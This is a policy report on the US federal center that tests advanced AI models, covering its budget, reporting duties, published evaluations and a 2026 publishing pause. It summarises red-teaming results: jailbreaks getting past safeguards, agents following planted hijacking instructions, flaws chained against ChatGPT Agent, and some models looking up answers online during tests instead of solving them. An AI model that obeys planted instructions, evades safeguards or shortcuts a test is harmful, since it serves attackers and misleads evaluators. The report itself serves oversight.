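# Annual reporting by the US federal center for AI evaluation

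## The Center, its work and the ways federal agencies report

The United States government tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through a small office in the Department of Commerce. Its staff measure what new AI models can do, look for ways to make them fail, write technical guidance and sign testing agreements with the companies that build them. The office has had three names in about three years and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or "the Center" in this report).

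The Center cannot order anyone to do anything, and no statute establishes it. Much of what its staff learn is secret because it concerns national security or belongs to a company. That makes the Center hard to hold to account. Congress cannot easily tell whether the Center's tests are good or whether anyone acts on them, and the public can tell even less. In the US, the usual answer to this sort of problem is a regular report to Congress, the public or both. Whether a report would help here depends on what the Center does and what the law already requires it to disclose.

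### Three names and a small budget

The Center began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration created it after a 2023 executive order on AI and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. Its purpose was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST's August 2024 press release *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

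In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security. The tasks he gave the Center leaned towards security and competition. They included testing for cyber and biological risks, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The Center got its third name in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. NIST last updated its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30. The Center's work hardly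 changed. The task list on its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" where he had "AI".

The Center's leadership has changed more than its tasks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that one director left within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identifies the April director as Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and attributes his removal to the White House. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

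Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center in fiscal year 2026, out of $1.85 billion for NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That is at most about half of one percent of NIST's funding, and the wording sets no minimum. IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the Center's total to roughly $15 million for the year. Comparisons with the UK's AI Security Institute depend on whether the loan is included. Transformer includes it and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the Center's, while ABC News uses the $10 million figure and puts it at eight times.

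The president requested $27 million for the Center for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million, part of which must pay for a grant program on the security of AI chips. IFP estimates that doing everything the administration has asked of the Center would cost $84 million a year. This includes $10.2 million for distributing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry, slightly more than the Center's entire current appropriation. Regular reporting would therefore be a real expense for the Center, even if it wanted to do it.

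The Center has less power than the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards that manufacturers must meet. The Center can test models but cannot set binding standards. A developer may decline to hand over a model, or may release one that did badly in testing. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the Center. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Center seems to have run tests days before the company took a model offline, but by Transformer's account the Center's findings had little influence on the outcome.

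### Four kinds of work

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. One example is NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model. The Center's staff judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. It matched GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, overall and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber tasks, which puts it about six months behind in general and about four months behind on cyber tasks.

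On the scale behind those comparisons, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance of solving it. Readers can therefore judge how large a gap is, and the assessment includes error bars and a description of its methods.

The GLM-5.2 assessment also included some red-teaming, in which people or tools act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. The testers tried "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist both better than other Chinese open-weight models had. But it helped develop cyber exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models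 did. NIST adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards anyway. Red-teaming results are harder to publish than capability scores because a full description of a successful attack also shows readers how to repeat it.

Standards and guidance are the most open part of the Center's work. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the Center invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft about testing language models with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can score. A newer draft in NIST's list of the Center's publications covers "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Comments on it close in February 2027. All such guidance is voluntary. Because it is written for others to read, outsiders can judge it without special reporting.

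The Center gets most of its access to American companies' unreleased models through voluntary agreements, which are non-binding and under which developers share models or information. The institute signed its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart and send the companies suggestions for making the models safer. Tests before release, called pre-deployment evaluations, matter most to accountability because nobody outside the company can check the results at that point.

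On May 5, 2026 the Center added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see their full capabilities. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The Center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, a 2025 policy program. According to the announcement, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

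Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link to that announcement was dead six days later. The link later redirected to the Center's home page. According to Transformer, the department gave no explanation. The public had learned the scale of the government's testing from a press release that no law required, and the department could withdraw it within the week.

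### Reporting duties that reach the Center anyway

Congress funds the Center but has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. Its staff work under NIST's general powers, which have included a mission to develop measurements and standards for AI since the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Bills such as the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee (2026) took up in June, would give the Center its own statute. Until one passes, the Center has no founding law that could include a reporting requirement, so the reporting duties that apply to it are those of NIST or the Commerce Department.

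The most regular of these is the budget. Every year NIST sends Congress a justification of its programs and their performance (for fiscal 2026, see NIST 2025). The extra money for the Center in the 2027 request would pay for rapid testing of advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in the United States and abroad. Congress learns from the budget what the Center wants to do and what it would cost, but the budget need not include what last year's tests found.

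Appropriations laws add some duties about money and organization. Under the 2026 act, as Federal Budget IQ describes it, agencies must give the appropriations committees a spending plan within 45 days and advance notice of layoffs, and may not move money or reorganize outside set limits. NIST's 2027 budget request records one resulting notice, about a reorganization, that went to the appropriations subcommittees on April 8, 2026. Required documents can also be late. In March, slides for NIST's outside advisory committee listed the year's spending plan as still under review within the executive branch (NIST, 2026). The rules apply to formal changes, so an informal request that staff report to the White House might never trigger a notice.

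The law also requires that advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to send Congress a yearly report on NIST through the secretary. The report can discuss the Center, but NIST is nearly two hundred times the Center's size, so the Center may get no more than a paragraph. The same is true of the Commerce Department's annual performance report, which covers the whole department.

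Congress could reach the Center most directly through "report language", the instructions that appropriations committees write into the reports accompanying their bills. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) explains that the House and Senate instructions for 2026 carried over into the final agreement unless negotiators changed them. The 2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the final explanatory statement the standing of a conference committee's statement, but the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that committee directions about spending do not bind an agency unless Congress puts them in the law itself. Agencies mostly follow such directions anyway, because the same committees write the next year's budget.

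So far the committees have made little use of this tool with the Center. In its report for 2027, the House Appropriations Committee directs NIST to brief it on measurement standards for honey within 180 days and on textile recycling within 90. It also orders a security framework for AI and public guidance on open-source models, but no briefing or report on the Center's evaluations, agreements or results.

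In *Senate Report 119-44*, the Senate Appropriations Committee noted that the Census Bureau and another Commerce Department agency had removed or altered public data sets. The committee demanded a briefing within 30 days and a written list of every affected data set, with the reasons, within 180 days. A committee could make the same kind of demand about deleted announcements or unpublished evaluations without a new law.

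### What each instrument can reveal

Suppose the Center tests an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and finds that the model can break into a hospital's network unaided. Who would learn of this depends a great deal on the kind of report the Center uses.

A mandated report is one that a statute requires an agency to send to Congress or one of its committees. It tends to contain little beyond what the statute requires. If the statute requires the number of evaluations the Center ran, the hospital finding appears only as part of that total. But the duty to report continues when directors or administrations change. Agencies do miss deadlines, and usually the only consequence is the committee's displeasure. Under a 2022 law, the Government Publishing Office posts mandated reports online, without the parts that the agency could withhold from a member of the public.

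A public report lets researchers check the method and hospitals prepare, and it gives the developer a reason to fix the problem. But the report could not include the attack itself, and possibly not the name of the model. Unless a law requires publication, the leadership can also end it, as the reported instruction of June 2026 to stop publishing model evaluations shows. One compromise is aggregate reporting, which means publishing totals or patterns, such as the figure of more than 40 evaluations, without naming the companies or models behind them. Aggregates conceal identities less well when they cover few companies. Only five developers appear in the agreements of 2024 and May 2026, so if a report counted a single severe cyber finding, people in the industry could probably guess whose model it was.

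A classified annex, which only readers with clearance can see, lets the agency publish the rest of the report and still tell Congress everything. The annex could include the hospital finding in full. But its readers could not quote it in a debate, and the public would have to take their word that the published part was a fair summary. An annex is also poorly suited to commercial secrets, because officials may classify information only if its release would damage national security, and a company's embarrassment or lost sales do not meet that test.

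Briefings are spoken reports to members of Congress or their staff. They are quick, can cover secret and commercial matters, and let listeners ask follow-up questions, but they may leave no record for anyone else to check. They also require someone competent to give them. IFP reports that briefings to policymakers on advanced AI are infrequent for lack of experts and tend to be "high-level and sanitized".

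Audits give an outside account of a federal agency's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) conducts them on behalf of Congress. Its auditors can demand records, interview staff and examine whether the Center's methods support its conclusions. They normally publish their findings and keep sensitive details in a restricted version. In the hospital case, they would be more likely to examine whether the Center warned the right agencies in time than to reveal the finding. Audits come after the event, and GAO can only recommend changes. It also has little access to a developer's own files, so its auditors would probably not see information the Center never collected.

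An inspector general works inside a department, auditing its programs, investigating misconduct and reporting to Congress twice a year. If a superior had pressured the Center's staff to soften the hospital finding, the Commerce Department's inspector general could read the emails and take statements. The office has authority only over the department, so pressure from the White House would be harder to trace. The president can also remove an inspector general after notifying Congress.

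### Requests for records, and three grounds for refusal

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask an agency for records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. FOIA does not require an agency to create new records, so if the Center has never recorded how often developers fix the flaws it finds, a request won't produce that figure. Three exemptions matter most for the Center's work.

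Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified, under an executive order, to protect national defense or foreign policy. Judges seldom overrule these decisions. The Center's task list refers to "unclassified evaluations", which should keep much of its work outside this exemption. But the May 2026 agreements support classified testing, and if more of the work becomes classified, more of the Center's records will be exempt from disclosure.

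Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, if that statute leaves the agency no choice about withholding it or sets particular criteria for doing so. One such statute governs cooperative research and development agreements, contracts under which federal laboratories work with outside partners. It bars disclosure of a partner's confidential business information and lets the laboratory withhold certain jointly produced results for up to five years. NIST's list includes one such agreement, between the Center and the nonprofit OpenMined. A bill to establish the Center could create another such protection, so its confidentiality clauses deserve as close a reading as its reporting clauses.

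Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government has obtained from a person, including a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read "confidential" broadly, to include at least information that its owner customarily keeps private and that the government has given an assurance of keeping private. Technical documents that a developer provides under a voluntary agreement would very likely qualify. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal employees who disclose such material without authority, so staff have a strong reason to be cautious.

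It is less clear whether the exemption covers a score that the Center's own staff produced by testing a company's model. The exemption protects information the government obtained from someone else, and in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let the Federal Reserve use it to withhold records of its own lending. By that reasoning, the Center's results might be open to release unless they would expose something the developer had supplied. A company would surely argue that they would, and the question seems unsettled for AI evaluations.

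None of this limits Congress as a body, because FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from it. A committee can therefore ask for the score, the name of the model and the company's reply. Committees sometimes choose to ask for less. For example, the House Appropriations Committee asked the Commerce Department for briefings on its revenue-sharing deals with subsidized chipmakers, but told it to leave out "any business sensitive information".

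## What the Center published between 2024 and May 2026

Between November 2024 and May 2026 the Center published five evaluations of named AI models. It issued the first two as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), jointly with the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), and the other three as CAISI. NIST's running list of the Center's publications has no other evaluations from that period, though it includes a lot of guidance and several posts about methods.

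| Published | Model tested | Developer | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic (US) | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards |
| December 18, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| September 30, 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | Capabilities, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
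| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | Capabilities, censorship, adoption |
| May 1, 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Capabilities, cost |

### Two American models in 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their findings before the model's release on October 22, 2024. Four weeks later, they published a version of those findings in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The institutes warned that differences this small might mean nothing.

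American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks and in most cases got past the built-in safeguards they were testing. British testers, who also used private jailbreaks, had the same result. The institutes added that other AI systems had shown similar weaknesses and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse. In biology, the model sometimes beat human experts on research questions when it had specialist software. The biology results came only from the American tests, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own.

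The full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), runs to more than 40 pages and includes the instructions that the testers gave their automated grader. This gave outsiders enough detail to draw their own conclusions. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took a much more alarmed view of the biology and safeguards results than the institutes did.

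*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the second joint report by US AISI and UK AISI, came out 13 days after OpenAI released o1. The institutes found o1 roughly level with its comparison models, except that it solved 18 of the 40 cyber challenges, including three on cryptography that no other model had solved. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other agencies helped the American team. The version tested had trouble using software tools, so staff adapted their setup to work around the problem and said they made no claims about other versions of o1. Results from any test before release may not apply to the released model, because the developer may keep changing it. The technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) opens with a section on such limits. Unlike the Claude report, the o1 report had no section on safeguards.

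These two are the only American models to which the Center devoted a published evaluation between 2024 and May 2026. Newer models have long since surpassed both.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The next one came more than nine months later. By then the Center had a new name and new instructions, and the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's description of the Center's tasks also includes assessing American systems, but does not mention publishing the results.

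NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Staff used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that the Center had built with universities and other federal agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

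The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. It solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cyber, which could mean percentage points or a ratio. The scores CAISI published with its Kimi evaluation in December help to interpret the phrase. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, V3.1 solved 54.8% and Opus 4 solved 66.7%, a difference of 12 percentage points, or 22% as a ratio. The gap was much wider on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 was barely a point behind the leader.

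DeepSeek's models also cost more to use. An American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, performed at a similar level for 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks.

In the security tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

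Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the Center called these findings preliminary, limited them to the areas it had tested and acknowledged that it could match models on cost only imperfectly. Ticong's (2025) *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that staff tested downloaded copies of the models rather than DeepSeek's own online service. A company can add filters to its service, so the 94% may not describe what users of DeepSeek's app would encounter. The Center later warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that security and safeguards results in particular might differ on the developer's service.

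Commerce Secretary Lutnick was less careful in the press release, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes "uncensored" AI models and so has a stake, but some of his complaints are sound. Outsiders cannot rerun private benchmarks. The Center looked for Chinese propaganda in the answers but not for an American equivalent, so the result cannot show which country's models are more biased overall. The evaluation also offered no evidence of hidden malicious code, although NIST never claimed in its summary that it did.

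The Center compared DeepSeek with only one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. Hartford was therefore wrong to write that it had included no other open models, such as Meta's Llama, but his complaint was partly right, because one model is a weak basis for comparison. NIST's summary also gives a single figure, 8%, for the American models together, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek's work on safeguards and how much from the difference between open and closed models.

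### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was shorter. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On Cybench the two had the same score. In Chinese, Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Staff had enlarged the set of questions since September, and they warned readers not to compare these figures with the earlier ones. (The Center returned to Moonshot in July 2026, when UK AISI and CAISI tested the cyber abilities of its Kimi K3.)

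The evaluation of V4 Pro drew more expert scrutiny. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was the most capable Chinese system it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier. The Center tested the model on nine benchmarks in five areas. It compared the results mainly with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini to compare cost.

To combine the benchmarks, the Center borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

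p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Staff find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and convert the abilities to points. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Because each model gets a single ability, the score cannot show that a model is good at mathematics and poor at hacking. For that, readers need the separate results.

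| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
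| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, part of their newsletter on open models, that the top three rows produce most of the gap. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on those rows. On the other six, it beats Opus 4.6 four times and never trails by more than five points. The Center's weighting adds to the effect. Staff gave each of the five areas equal weight and divided it equally among the benchmarks in that area. That rule gives the top three of the nine benchmarks here half of the total weight, because the hacking challenges and the abstract puzzles each make up an entire area.

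Brand and Lambert objected that the Center ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the full score, that PortBench is private, and that the Center scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. All three points are true, and the Center had disclosed them.

The gap may still be real. A developer can tune a model to public benchmarks or accidentally train it on their answers, and either could produce this pattern of strong public scores and weaker private ones. The Center describes two of its sets, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as held out to prevent this. Results on the mathematics tests are so close to the maximum score that they hardly distinguish the models. The Center also says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which would rule out picking the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

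Brand and Lambert objected more broadly to how the Center ran the models. Its coding tests use a simple program that lets the model type commands, with a fixed limit on the amount of text. Developers train their models to work inside much richer tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the two writers think a fair comparison would give every model the tools and prompts it works best with. This would probably raise all the scores, but it is hard to say whether it would narrow the gap. Brand thinks the real gap between the best open models and the closed ones is small, while Lambert thinks it is larger.

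Other estimates suggest that CAISI's figure of eight months is somewhat high but not unreasonable. Brand and Lambert cite an index from the research group Epoch AI that puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* estimates the American lead over China at about seven months and quotes DeepSeek's own paper, in which DeepSeek concedes three to six. That concession weakens the contrast CAISI drew between its eight months and DeepSeek's self-reported scores, which CAISI read as putting V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI also gave margins of error for the models' scores but none for the eight months.

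The new evaluation reversed the previous September's finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the one comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Staff disclosed that they had left out two benchmarks for technical reasons. The Center led with the cost result, which counts against the harshest reading of the 2025 report, that the Center writes only to disparage Chinese models.

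### The share that became public

In an announcement released four days after the V4 Pro evaluation, NIST counted "more than 40 such evaluations" as "completed". People sometimes misreport this figure as the number published.

The Center published five of more than 40 evaluations, or slightly under 12.5%. But the share depends on what NIST counted as an evaluation, which it did not define. The sentence before the figure is about the Center's agreements with developers, so "such" may refer only to tests under those agreements. The Center can download Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, so its three reports on them may not belong in the count. That would leave the two reports from 2024, or at most 5%. If NIST counted each model separately, the September 2025 report would count three times and the published total would be seven, or at most 17.5%.

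By any of these counts, the Center left more than four-fifths of its evaluations unpublished. Some of the 40 may have been quick checks of a new version or a single safeguard, so the Center doesn't necessarily hold 35 unpublished reports as long as the one on Claude. In its announcement, the Center didn't break down the total by company, year or subject, though it could have done so without revealing anyone's secrets.

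### What the companies disclosed

The Center's reports on Chinese models used American models as the baseline. But after 2024, most of what the public learned about the Center's red-teaming of American systems came from their developers. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the American and British institutes.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Center found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. The Center's staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then found they could get around those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack,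 which worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

This is the clearest public evidence that the Center's testing has made a product safer. It includes the product's name, the number of flaws, their possible effect and the time taken to fix them. The Center had access to ChatGPT Agent before release, but its team red-teamed the released version, so a count of only pre-deployment evaluations might not have included this work.

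Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is broader but less detailed. Anthropic had given both institutes early versions of its "Constitutional Classifiers", a system that screens conversations with its models for attempts at misuse. The testers also received unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests from the classifiers. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign the system rather than just patch it, and the company was still working on its response to another. But Anthropic mostly credits "government red-teamers" or both institutes together, so readers cannot tell which flaws the American team found.

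The Center added almost nothing to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts about their work together. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a three-paragraph notice that refers readers to the companies' posts and gives no findings, and UK AISI did the same.

There are decent reasons to let a company publish first. It knows when a flaw is fixed and what it can safely describe, and an official account might discourage the company from sharing its systems at all. But the company also chooses what to leave out. Neither post lists everything the testers found or says how many flaws remained open, and both companies used their posts to show that they take safety seriously. In 2024 the American institute itself told the public that its testers could get around Claude's safeguards in most cases, but a year later the public had to hear such things from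 Anthropic.

### How far outsiders could check the work

The Center's published evaluations gave competent readers a lot of detail. Brand and Lambert could trace the gap to three benchmarks because the Center had published every score. Staff also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that they were running V4 Pro correctly. In a separate post on methods, the Center disclosed that models in its tests sometimes found answers online instead of solving the task. On Cybench, staff found GPT-5 doing this three times and OpenAI's o3 once.

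The Center does not seem to have replied directly to Hartford or to Brand and Lambert. It had promised a fuller account of its scoring method, and the closest thing to one is an appendix to the July 2026 report on GLM-5.2. For the mathematics tests in that report, staff used a prompt the developer had supplied and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. This partly meets the demand for prompts suited to each model and supports Brand and Lambert's view that the setup matters. However, PortBench remained private, and V4 Pro's hacking score was still an estimate.

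Changes in what the Center tested made its findings harder for outsiders to follow over time. DeepSeek's poor resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks was the most alarming result of September 2025, but the V4 Pro evaluation included no security or safeguards tests, so readers could not tell whether DeepSeek had improved. The Kimi evaluation also included none. ARC-AGI-2, which had counted heavily against V4 Pro in May, was missing from the July results for GLM-5.2. The Center may have had good reasons for each change, such as time or money, but it was not obliged to explain them.

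Even with these publications, outsiders could not check the methods of the evaluations that stayed private, which covered the models the Center could test only with a company's cooperation. Nor could they find out whether the Center had missed something serious or a developer had ignored its advice. The published reports on Chinese models are weak evidence on those points, because the Center had no partner to protect and no release to influence in those cases.

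Members of Congress used the reports the Center did publish. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the September 2025 report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In a letter of June 26, 2026, Senator Ted Budd asked two senior White House officials to let the Center keep publishing, and cited both DeepSeek evaluations as examples of its public value (Budd, 2026).

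## The June 2026 instruction to stop publishing model evaluations

Budd was reacting to a June 9, 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which cited unnamed sources as saying that Trump administration officials had told the Center to pause its public reports on AI models. A week earlier, the president had signed an executive order that put security agencies in charge of testing how well AI models can hack.

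### The executive order of June 2

Most of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), concerns the defense of government computers. Section 3 covers the most advanced AI models. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, but the order never mentions the Center.

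The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consulting a list of officials that includes no one from NIST. The phrase isn't entirely clear. It most naturally refers to the determination about the threshold, but it comes right after a clause about sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Budd took it to mean that the director also decides when to share them. On either reading, the order doesn't require anyone to report the results to Congress or the public.

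Section 3 also sets up a voluntary review before release. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order rules out any mandatory license or permit and commits the government to protecting developers' confidential information.

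The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the review could fail if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the Center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. So anything the Center published about American models before June was voluntary, and officials could stop publishing without breaking any agreement or law that required it.

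### The instruction and the weeks after it

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told the Center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

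The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but some others in the administration thought it gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger Center the week before.

The pause was to last while officials carried out the order, so it should end at some point. The order set a deadline of August 1 for both the secret tests and the voluntary review, but Gizmodo mentions no end date for the pause. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor explained the instruction, telling the Journal only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

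On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an August 3 letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. It let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Outsiders had no official test result by which to judge either the shutdown or the decision to end it.

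### What stopped and what continued

NIST's list of the Center's publications includes three assessments of Chinese models published after June, along with new guidance. One of the Center's partners also published a benchmark. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the Center had "stopped publishing its research".

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Publisher |
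|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model | The Center |
| July 23 | Assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model | The Center and UK AISI |
| September 17 | Assessment of the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model | The Center |
| October 28 | DualChem, a benchmark on chemistry | Scale AI |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | The Center |

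*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, gives the September date. The Center's list for the same months includes no evaluation of an American model.

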